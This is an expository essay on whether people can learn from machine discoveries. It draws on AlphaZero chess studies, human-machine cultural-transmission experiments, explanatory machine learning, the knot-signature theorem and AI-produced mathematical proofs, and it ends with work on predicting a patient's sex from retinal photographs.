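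Every puzzle counts once for players who studied its concept and once for players who did not, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. If players improve equally on all twelve concepts, they have learned something about AlphaZero or about puzzles in general, but not the particular concepts.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used another kind of control in a study that taught basic chess tactics. Some learners saw recommended moves with useful explanations, some saw them with placebo explanations that had no real content, and some saw only the moves. For grandmasters, a suitable placebo would be AlphaZero's lines from random positions, the same material the researchers gave the student network.

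The experiment would also need many more players. Suppose half of the observed 22-point rise came from the concepts, so that players score 47% on concepts they have studied and 36% on the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 310 answers on studied concepts and 310 on the others. With twelve puzzles of each kind per player, they would need at least 26 players, and probably more because answers from the same person are correlated.

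Fewer than 26 active players are at the level of the original four, so a larger study would have to include ordinary grandmasters, who might find the concepts too hard to learn from examples alone. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that other players may need to be taught in other ways. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, whose replies would help them understand why a natural move fails.

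To test the calculation argument, the researchers could ask players to list every move they consider before choosing one. A player who lists the bishop move to g5 and rejects it already had the idea but misjudged the consequences. If players who have studied a concept start listing its moves more often than the control group, while still rejecting them in the near misses, then studying the concept has changed which moves they consider.

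As Lomasov and colleagues note, the grandmaster study used only standard chess. Success on a puzzle from move 9 may therefore depend partly on which openings a player has memorised. Testing players on positions from Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, would remove that help and show whether they can apply an idea in unfamiliar positions. The answers would have to come from an engine that plays Chess960 well, because AlphaZero trained on the standard starting position.

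Finally, the players should take another test a month or two later, without seeing AlphaZero's lines again. Their tournament games would be the most natural evidence, but enough suitable positions could take years to come up. In the meantime, researchers could have them play training games from chosen positions where the concept applies. Researchers could do all this without access to AlphaZero, which remains private. The published puzzles are enough to begin with, and they could use Leela Chess Zero to produce more.

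## Controlled experiments on teaching people what a machine found

The grandmaster study had only four players and no control group, and it counted a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it. Researchers can avoid these problems with small invented tasks, where they know the best solution and can assign hundreds of people at random to learn with or without a machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, did this with 1,155 people recruited online.

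### Three losses first

Each player moved through a network of 12 points joined by 30 links. Every link had a reward of −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. Players made ten moves and could see only the links leading out of the point they were on. The 400-point links were all in one part of the network, and getting there took at least three moves that each lost 50 points. Players who avoided losses could still collect 200 points on many moves. The best possible scores were:

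Avoiding losses: 10 × 200 = 2,000

Accepting three losses: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

A player who accepts the losses can be 750 points behind after three moves and doesn't take the lead until the seventh. Someone who tries one or two losses and then returns to the safe links learns only that losses lower the score.

The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, using a method related to TD-Gammon's. The network estimates *Q*, the total reward to expect after a move, and training pulls each estimate towards

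*y* = *r* + 0.99 × max *Q*′

where *r* is the reward for the move and max *Q*′ is the best estimate available from the next point. Once the network has found the 400-point links, their value spreads backwards, one move at a time, to the losses that lead to them. Like the people, the network saw only the links in front of it. But it made 20,000 attempts in about five minutes of training, while a person managed six. Even so, it settled on avoiding losses before it found the better strategy.

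### Passing the strategy on

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half contained only people. The others had three machines and five people in the first generation, and only people after that.

From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. For each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks without help, and these solutions became the lessons for the next generation. Players also described their strategy in writing, but later generations didn't see the descriptions.

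One of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the better strategy, and four others then learned it. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the machines. Nine of these populations kept it to the end and six lost it. In the generation that learned directly from the machines, people scored about 405 points more than people in the same generation of the human-only populations. In the last generation, the difference was 229 points, with a 95% interval of 72 to 407.

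In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of people wrote that one should accept losses on purpose, while almost nobody in the human-only populations did. These answers and the scores on new networks are good evidence that many people had learned a general rule, since they could not have memorised a path through a network they had never seen.

However, some of the nine populations kept the strategy only in a loose sense. A population counted as keeping it if its best player in every generation averaged more than 2,000 points, even if the other seven players had not learned it. The experiment also followed only four generations after the machines. If populations went on losing the strategy at the same rate, only about three of the 15 would still have it after ten generations. Outside the laboratory, though, people could have written it down for their successors.

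### Hard to find but easy to learn

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change how people solve problems. People must be unlikely to find it unaided, able to learn it and pass it on, and able to see that it works better.

The researchers had to adjust the task to meet these conditions. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without the machines and could not learn strategies that needed a long, exact series of moves. The final task therefore shows that a discovery can be both hard to find and easy to learn, but it gives little evidence of how many of a real machine's discoveries are both. AlphaZero's queen move to a1, which depends on checking every variation, is closer to the strategies that people could not learn in the pilots.

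The researchers used a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents to vary the conditions separately. Each human-like agent made ten tries at finding a strategy and aimed only 1% of them at the better one. If each try aimed at the better strategy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all 400 agents together have about a 4% chance of finding it. Five machines that make 1,000 tries each, and aim half of them at the better strategy, have a 92% chance. With the same bias as the people, the machines' chance would be only 5%, and with no bias but only ten tries each, it would be 2.5%. In this example, the machines' advantage depends on both making more tries and lacking the human bias.

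The simulated populations did not keep strategies that were hard to learn. They also lost good strategies when scores were noisy or when agents gave scores too little weight. In the network experiment, people saw average scores before choosing whom to copy, and 87% chose the highest scorer. Outside the experiment, advantages can be much harder to see. Backgammon players kept slotting with a 4-1 for years because it lost them only a few hundredths of a point per game on average.

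People also had little time to find the better strategy on their own. Half the participants finished the whole study in less than 14 minutes. The researchers found no significant sign that extra practice made people less averse to losses, but nobody practiced for more than a few minutes. One novice in 600 found the strategy in that time, so its difficulty is not comparable to that of an idea chess masters have missed for generations.

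### An earlier experiment where the gain disappeared

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, a 2022 study by Brinkmann and different co-authors, used a similar task but found no lasting improvement. Its 177 participants could see all the rewards and had 15 seconds to enter a path of eight moves through each network of six nodes. The worst moves lost them 100 points.

For each of 800 networks, the researchers ran two chains of eight players, one with only people and one with an algorithm as the second player. Each player saw the previous player's path and score, then played the same network. They tuned the algorithm to play about as well as a person but with the opposite bias, so it readily explored paths that began with a large loss.

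In networks where avoiding large losses was a mistake, the person immediately after the algorithm gained about 31 points. The next person gained about 13, which could have been due to chance, and later players gained nothing. People copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human whose path had scored equally well. They did not know which paths came from the algorithm, so distrust of machines cannot explain the difference. They also copied less from human players whose paths included more large losses.

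The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different outcomes:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's skill | About the same as a person's | Better than almost everyone's |
| Whom people copied | The previous player | Their choice of five players |
| Practice | One attempt after each demonstration | Repeating the moves, then trying alone, on four networks |
| What they could learn | Mainly a path through one network | A rule for nearly all the networks |

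Having several learners also makes a strategy less likely to be lost. Suppose each learner has a 50% chance of picking it up from someone who knows it. In a single chain, it reaches the fourth learner only one time in 16. If eight people learn from players who know it, all eight fail only one time in 256. The risk of loss was higher in the real populations, partly because each learner could choose from only five of the previous eight players, so if just one person knew the strategy, many learners never had the chance to copy it.

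Brinkmann and colleagues suggested in 2022 that improvements might last if people encountered the algorithm repeatedly. In a 2026 experiment, most populations kept the strategy even though the machines appeared only in the first generation, so repeated contact was not necessary. But this experiment differed from the earlier one in too many ways to show which change made the strategy last.

### Giving people the rule

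Participants in the network experiments had to work out the strategy from examples, as the grandmasters did. Another group of researchers has tested giving people a machine's discovery as an explicit rule. They use inductive logic programming, in which a program learns logical rules from examples. The method suits Michie's criterion for ultra-strong learning because the machine's knowledge is already in symbolic form.

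Muggleton and colleagues first examined what makes such rules easy to understand. They gave 78 cognitive science students short programs about family relations, sometimes with all the familiar names removed. A student might read that *X* is *p* of *Y* if *X* is *p*1 of some *Z* and *Z* is *p*1 of *Y*. Further lines defined *p*1 using two basic relations. In this example, *p*1 means "parent", so *p* means "grandparent". The students answered seven questions about each program and tried to name the relation.

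Students who named the grandparent relation correctly averaged 6.6 correct answers out of seven, compared with 5.0 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", a harder relation defined in terms of itself, the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. Recognising a familiar idea may make a rule easier to use, but perhaps stronger students were better at both naming the relation and answering the questions.

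An intermediate concept can also make a rule shorter. The definition of a great-grandparent takes eight lines, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, but three if it can use the concept "parent". Yet this helped the students in only one version of the task, and the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.09).

The second experiment tested Michie's criterion directly, using a relation with the same structure as "grandparent". People could not learn the relation from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly when given the rule that a program called Metagol had learned. Some rules are therefore hard for people to infer but easy to use once stated, like the strategy of accepting three losses. But the idea of a grandparent was already familiar to almost everyone, so the experiment tested teaching rather than discovery.

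### When explanations do harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues tested whether a machine could teach people to play a simple game. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game so that people would not rely on what they already knew. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands. A player wins by claiming all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. These combinations correspond to the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses.

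A program learned when a player can force a win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and then use the rule for winning in two.

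Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more. In training, everyone learned which of two moves was right, but only half also received the machine's explanation in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 of the 90 people in an online sample, 29 in each group, and excluded those whose first scores were unusually high or low.

The explanations made no difference to positions with a win in one. They helped with wins in two (*p* = 0.028), but performance on wins in three fell after people received them (*p* = 0.005). Correcting for the three kinds of position tested lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which only the harmful effect meets. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, and a student sample had only nine people in the comparison. The evidence that explanations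 can hurt is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help, but both come from one small group.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if the rule is simple enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because people can already see when a line is nearly complete. The rule for winning in three moves saves effort but is too long, so people remember only part of it.

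To measure length, the researchers assumed that people search through the possible rules until they find one that fits. With the four rule templates and two basic notions in this game, the number of possible rules with *n* clauses is at most

(4 × 2³)ⁿ = 32ⁿ.

Four clauses give about a million possibilities, and the seven clauses in the rule for winning in three give about 34 billion. The students' written answers suggested they could handle up to four clauses, and the online participants only two. These limits need testing on new people and new rules, because they came from the same experiment they are meant to explain.

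Teaching a long rule in parts is one way to stay inside the window. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some also rediscovered strategies that divide a problem into smaller ones.

### Explanations from language models

In these experiments, people wrote or designed the wording of the explanations. Language models could write an explanation for every new rule or chess position, and recent studies have begun to test how useful such explanations are.

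In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used language models to describe Stockfish's plans for 100 puzzles. They gave the models Stockfish's best move at each turn and up to three of the opponent's best replies. A player then tried to solve each puzzle with its description. To see whether the description covered more than the main line, the researchers tried several replies at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst.

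The descriptions helped both people and language models. When the players were language models, a list of relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", usually helped very little because it did not specify what to do. Summarizing AlphaZero's Qc1 as "switch wings" has the same weakness. But Cui and colleagues measured how well players could follow a plan while reading it, so the results do not show whether players could manage without it.

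Ai and colleagues tested people without help in their 2025 trial. A logic program had learned how to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the suspects as evenly as it can. If a fraction *p* of them is in the smaller group, the information gained is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A test that divides eight suspects four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that divides them one and seven gives only 0.54. Dividing the possibilities evenly also works for finding a blockage in a system of water pipes or a number in an ordered list, so the researchers could check whether people applied what they had learned to other problems.

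They recruited 150 people and analysed 144. Forty learned by themselves, 62 received explanations that language models had written from the program's rules, and 42 received short explanations by human experts. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 new problems. The language models' explanations gave no significant advantage with circuits, pipes or lists. A study of this size could easily miss a small benefit, but it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations between the first two groups.

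The researchers had checked the explanations for errors. Three language models had rated this kind of explanation above the hand-written templates that had taught people successfully in earlier experiments, though two of the three also wrote explanations for the study. The explanations' length may have been the problem. The experts' advice on choosing a test took three sentences, which said to compare the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the most even division. The language model's version introduced four named tools, such as an "Optimal Test Finder", and a five-step procedure.

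*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reasonably argues that a useful explanation depends on a good move. The circuit trial shows that good advice is not enough if the explanation obscures it. The language models in that trial, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones might explain the strategy better. But Press and Golubev found that newer models do not always produce good explanations of chess moves either.

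The experts' short explanations seemed to help some people. Among the 56 participants who did better on their first problem, those who read the explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who learned alone (*p* = 0.046). This result comes from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so it needs to be replicated. One possible reason for it is that people need some grasp of a problem before an explanation is useful to them.

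The stronger participants were still beginners who had met the circuits a few minutes earlier, and the rule they had to learn fits in a sentence, so their results don't show that grandmasters would benefit even more. An expert has years of habits to overcome, and what remains to be learned from AlphaZero may be impossible to state briefly. Researchers could test this by giving strong chess players the same AlphaZero positions with a brief explanation, a long one or none, and then asking them to solve new positions alone.

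## A theorem about knots found by inspecting a trained network

The people who designed the invented tasks already knew the best strategy. In pure mathematics, a discovery can be new to everyone and still be checked without relying on any model, because someone can prove it. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a neural network on measurements of knots, worked out which measurements its predictions depended on, and arrived at a theorem. The team combined DeepMind researchers with mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney.

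### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop.

The signature, *σ*, is an algebraic invariant. Mathematicians calculate it by taking a surface whose edge is the knot and recording in a table how loops on the surface wind around one another. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this table minus the number of negative ones, and for a knot it is always even.

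Other invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has a hyperbolic geometry, in which straight lines that start out parallel spread apart. Only one such geometry fits each of these knots, so the volume of the space is an invariant of the knot.

Some of the measurements describe a tube around the knot. One closed path on the tube's surface, the meridian, goes once around the tube the short way, and another, the longitude, runs once along the whole knot. Cutting the surface along both paths and flattening it gives a parallelogram. The longitude side has length *λ*, and the complex number *μ* describes the meridian side. The real part of *μ* is how far the meridian side extends parallel to the longitude side, and the imaginary part is how far it extends perpendicular to it.

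### What the network depended on

The researchers suspected that the geometry of a knot might predict its signature, but they had no formula in mind. They trained a small network, with three layers of 300 units, to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of knots outside its training data, compared with a baseline of 25%. When it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest possible error.

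This showed that there was a pattern, though not what it was. To find out which measurements mattered, the researchers used attribution, which scores each input by its influence on the network. The score for measurement *xᵢ* was

*rᵢ* = average of |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*|,

where *L* is the prediction error and the average is over all the knots in a data set. A high score means that a small change in the measurement changes the error a lot. Researchers also use attribution on medical images, where no proof can confirm what it suggests.

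The three numbers that stood out were *λ* and the two parts of *μ*. A new network trained on these three alone did as well as the original. The researchers also retrained the original network ten times to see how much the scores varied. This was sensible because separately trained copies of AlphaZero had favored different replies in the Ruy Lopez.

### The natural slope

Attribution did not show how to combine the three numbers. The mathematicians did that, by defining a quantity they called the natural slope:

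slope(*K*) = Re(*λ*/*μ*) = *λ* Re(*μ*)/|*μ*|²

Here *K* is the knot and Re means the real part. If you leave the meridian at a right angle and walk straight along the tube until you meet the meridian again, you have gone once along the knot, minus some number of turns around the tube. That number is the slope, and it doesn't have to be a whole number. It is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle and far from zero if it is very skewed.

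The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. A straight-line formula using only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the original network. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, the paper that contains the proof, give these examples:

| Knot | *λ* | *μ* | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02*i* | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
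| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51*i* | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives the right signature for the first knot but −10 for the second. Other mathematicians had defined similar quantities, but none seem to have connected hyperbolic geometry with the signature.

### A conjecture that failed

The researchers first conjectured that the gap between twice the signature and the slope is never much larger than the volume. In symbols, there are constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

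|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂.

Several large data sets supported the conjecture. The mathematicians then built about 36,000 knots from braids with repeated twists to try to disprove it, and some of these knots were counterexamples.

According to the proof paper, twisting can widen the gap between the slope and 2*σ*. Suppose three strands of a knot run in the same direction, and we keep adding full twists to them. Each twist lowers the slope by about 9 but lowers 2*σ* by only about 8, so the gap grows by about 1. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so with enough twists the bound fails whatever constants are chosen. With four strands, each twist lowers both quantities by about 16, so the gap stays roughly the same.

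The problem had not shown up in more than two million ordinary knots, much as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones had not shown up in its games against itself. To find the problem, a person had to think about where the pattern might fail.

The corrected statement, which the mathematicians proved, is that some constant *c* satisfies

|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*)/inj(*K*)³

for every hyperbolic knot. The injectivity radius, inj(*K*), measures how tight the space around the knot gets. It is roughly the largest radius at which a ball centred anywhere outside the tube still does not run into itself. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in the space, which makes inj(*K*) small and the permitted gap large. The radius is seldom very small for other knots. It had also scored fairly high in the attribution, so the network may have supplied a second hint here.

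The theorem does not give a value for *c*. The data show that it must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think 0.3 may be enough.

### Why the theorem is true

The proof explains why the signature and the slope are related, which the correlation could not. The mathematicians divided the space around the knot into tetrahedra, using at most a constant times vol(*K*)/inj(*K*)³ of them, and built a surface from these pieces with the knot as its edge. Where the surface meets the tube, its edge winds around *n* times, where *n* is the even number closest to the slope. Gordon and Litherland had already proved that the signature can be calculated from any such surface, and that it equals *n*/2 plus a correction limited by how complicated the surface is. This surface has few pieces, so the correction is small and the signature must be close to half the slope.

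The network had no information about surfaces. It received a list of numbers for each knot, without even the knot's shape.

The theorem also helped with a problem about spaces made from knots. Mathematicians can make a new space by removing the tube around a knot and gluing it back differently, and they label each way of gluing with a fraction. Most fractions give a hyperbolic space, and the theorem implies that the exceptions lie in a limited range around −2*σ*. For one well-known knot, −2*σ* is 16, and the exceptions run from 16 to 20. Davies and colleagues believe that nobody had noticed this connection between *σ* and the exceptions before.

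### Did it take deep learning?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the AI had received too much credit. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, split the knot project into eleven steps and found that machine learning had contributed to only two. A shorter version of the list looks like this:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the signature and the geometric measurements | Mathematicians |
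| Calculate them for 2.7 million knots | Conventional software |
| Show that the measurements predict the signature | Neural network |
| Narrow them down to three numbers | Attribution |
| Combine the three into the natural slope | Mathematicians |
| Propose the first conjecture and find where it fails | Mathematicians, with software |
| Correct the conjecture and prove it | Mathematicians |

Davis argues that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. The network had about 200,000 adjustable weights but only a dozen inputs. Three of those inputs mattered, and a simple formula connects them to the signature.

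This is probably right, although the simplest method would have missed part of the pattern. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite Re(*μ*), but the same *λ*, so in a collection with equal numbers of knots and mirror images, *λ* by itself would have no correlation with the signature. It matters only in combination with *μ*. A statistician would have needed a method that allows for such combinations, as many older methods do.

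Davis also objects to the claim that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition, because teachers do not give students an intuition by reporting that a pattern holds in most of a million examples. On this view, the mathematicians used the network to learn which conjectures were worth their time, and gained their intuition by thinking about the geometry.

DeepMind (2021) gives the hint more credit. It says attribution guided Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the natural slope, and notes that existing theory had not suggested the relationship. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), Geordie Williamson, another of the mathematicians, argues more modestly that deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns, guessing where counterexamples might be and choosing what to calculate next.

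Davis and the researchers hardly disagree about who did what. He accepts their account of how they used the network, and they describe their attribution method as broadly similar to a classical statistical one. Someone could have found the pattern years earlier with simpler tools, but nobody had, even though many people had studied the field closely. The network may have helped mainly by making a vague suspicion easy to test.

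### Polynomials from permutations

The network contributed more to the team's second project, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. These polynomials are important in the mathematics of symmetry, and each one belongs to a pair of permutations, or orderings of a list. The pair also has a graph, called its Bruhat interval, whose points are the permutations that lie between the two and whose arrows are the swaps that connect them. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the graph determines the polynomial, even without labels identifying the permutations. For lists of nine items, the graph can have 362,880 points, too many for a person to take in.

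A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled graphs with accuracies of 63% to 98%. Accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99% when the researchers gave it only a part of each graph that earlier work had suggested. They then used attribution to find the most influential points. Swaps involving the first or last item in the list were unusually common among them, which the researchers had not expected.

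This led them to split each graph into a hypercube (a cube with any number of dimensions) and the graph of a shorter list. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2022) proves that a formula applied to one particular split always gives the right polynomial. But an unlabelled graph may have several such splits, and there is no way to tell which is the one in the proof. They conjectured that the formula works for every split, and checked this for about three million graphs. If true, the new conjecture would settle the older one for permutations.

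Davis agrees that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network here, because the inputs were enormous and their relation to the polynomial was complicated. But the mathematicians had designed the network around what they already knew about calculating these polynomials.

Progress was gradual for several years. Mathematicians proved the hypercube conjecture for graphs that start from the unshuffled list. In May 2026, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* still called the approach very promising and proved a related conjecture for one class of splits. That October, OpenAI released a proof of the Lusztig–Dyer conjecture that one of its unreleased models had produced.

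That proof does not by itself settle the hypercube conjecture, which also gives a way to calculate the polynomial. Other work on the subject has continued. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, break the problem into smaller pieces and study a stronger conjecture, which remains open. Two AI models working together suggested one of the paper's theorems and its proof, as well as a formula that the mathematicians then proved themselves.

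### Proofs that arrive before the understanding

In the knot project, people had to understand the pattern before they could prove it, but AI systems can now produce a proof before people understand the pattern. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The October release covered hundreds of problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to problems.

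In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded to this kind of progress in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists worry that AI companies produce answers too quickly for this to happen, and that the ideas in those answers will stay undeveloped unless mathematicians are willing to work on them.

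Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that understanding is the goal but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. A community could come to understand an AI's proof in the same way.

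OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's newer proofs as "raw research data", and OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited volunteers to rewrite the October papers, which can be hard to follow. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes that universities give "motivated explanations" the academic credit that new proofs have long received.

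Shortening a proof is one way to understand it. After OpenAI's model ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have disrupted the expected pattern of the primes, mathematicians competed to simplify the argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened it to three pages. He built on a version by Ben Green of Oxford, who claimed no human originality for his version, and the simplifiers also used AI. A proof's short length makes it easier to learn from but doesn't show that anyone has done so.

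Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, first asks an AI for the main ideas, then tries to fill in the details alone and returns with questions when stuck. This resembles Shahade's advice to chess players to work backwards from the engine's move. Kerr has an advantage over people who read language models' explanations of faulty circuits, because a mathematician can check each step.

### An idea that people used again

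A better sign of understanding is that mathematicians can use an idea from a machine's proof to solve other problems. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) documents such a case, in which the idea came from the output of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, on a problem about primitive sets.

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes are an example. To measure the size of such a set *A*, mathematicians add up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it. In the 1960s, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers in *A* are very large, the total cannot be much more than 1. The best upper bound anyone had proved was about 1.399.

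The new idea is to start from a number *n* and repeatedly divide it by something chosen at random. The chance of dividing by *q* is

*Λ*(*q*)/log *n*,

where *q* must divide *n*, and *Λ*(*q*) is log *p* if *q* is a power of the prime *p* and zero otherwise. From 12, for example, the next number is 4 with probability 0.44, and 6 or 3 with probability 0.28 each.

Every number in the resulting chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set *A* can contain at most one of them. The chances of the chain landing on each member of *A* then add up to at most 1. If one picks the starting numbers so that the chance of landing on *a* is at least about 1/(*a* log *a*), the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over *A* cannot be much more than 1.

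Alexeev and colleagues used variations of this method to prove another conjecture from the same period, about long chains of numbers in which each number divides the next. They also proved a corrected version of a conjecture that experts had seen as unifying the subject, and found a shorter proof that no primitive set has a larger total than the primes. These results differ from the model's original problem, so the idea was useful beyond its first proof.

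Mathematicians had known the function *Λ* for more than a century, and earlier papers had implicitly used a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor. Yet no one seems to have noticed the random version of this chain in the decades since Erdős's first major paper on the subject in 1935. A new combination of known parts can still count as a discovery by King's standard.

It is harder to say how much people learned to do without AI, because it also helped with several of the later results. But the mathematicians could explain why the method works and place it within a theory that also covers the older chain. Some also extended it. Tao suspected that a set of weights would stay exactly balanced as the chain moved, another mathematician proved that such weights exist, and two more independently found a formula for them.

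## Medicine: signals in eye images, X-rays and blood

When a network finds a pattern in medical data, researchers have to measure it again in new patients, which can take years. They can't prove it, as mathematicians proved the pattern that attribution had suggested in knots, or score it in seconds with an engine, as chess players can with a move.

Testing on new patients is necessary because medical data often contain accidental cues. Suppose a hospital takes 80% of its images of sick people with one scanner and 80% of its images of healthy people with another. A network that has only learned to tell the scanners apart will be right 80% of the time. It will do just as well on images held back from training, because those come from the same two scanners. The mistake shows up only on images where scanner and disease are unrelated, where accuracy drops to 50%.

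Something similar happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups trained networks to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays. Slides from the National Academies describe a 2021 audit of such networks by DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues. Some predictions depended on sensible evidence, such as clear lower lungs, but others depended on medical devices in the picture or the marker that shows which side is left. According to the slides, such shortcuts affected six published papers and hundreds of related models.

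Medical studies usually report a network's accuracy as an AUC (also written AUROC). This is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photograph shows the fovea, the small spot that gives the sharpest vision, and the blood vessels spreading out from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors could not tell from it whether the patient was male or female. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin and colleagues at Google, 2018) reported a network that predicted the patient's sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97.

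Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted that nobody had replicated the result. They were writing in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter about a paper of the same name. Others have since come close. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network by Korot and colleagues with an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on images from another source, so some of what it had learned was specific to the original collection, but it kept most of its advantage over guessing.

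Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps of the pixels that most affected the predictions. They highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the images examined and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps show where the difference might be but not what it is. Orgad and colleagues make the same complaint about radiology, where a doctor needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on a clinically relevant feature, not which pixels mattered.

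Ipek Oruc's group at the University of British Columbia tried to get from pixels to features. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated the explanations only as a source of ideas, and then tested the ideas by measuring eyes. They worked in four phases:

1. Train a network to tell male from female retinas.
2. Study its heat maps, and use the network to alter photographs so that it rates them as more male or more female. Write down every difference these suggest.
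3. Measure each difference in 100 new images.
4. Measure the ones that hold up in another 400.

The network trained on about 3,300 images, roughly 1/540 as many as Poplin and colleagues had used, and its AUC was only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. But the photographs altered to look "more male" consistently gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The researchers used these changes to form 14 hypotheses, each predicting the direction of a measurable difference.

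They reported that nine of the 14 held up in the first 100 images and five in the next 400. The table gives each difference in standard deviations.

| Measurement | 100 images | 400 images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching points in the vessels (more in men) | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Vessel branches (more in men) | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Area around the optic disc (darker in men) | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
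| Total vessel length (greater in men) | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple (greater in men) | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Optic disc area (larger in men) | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter nearest the temple (greater in men) | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | No |
| Vessel-free zone around the fovea (smaller in men) | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole image (greater in men) | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

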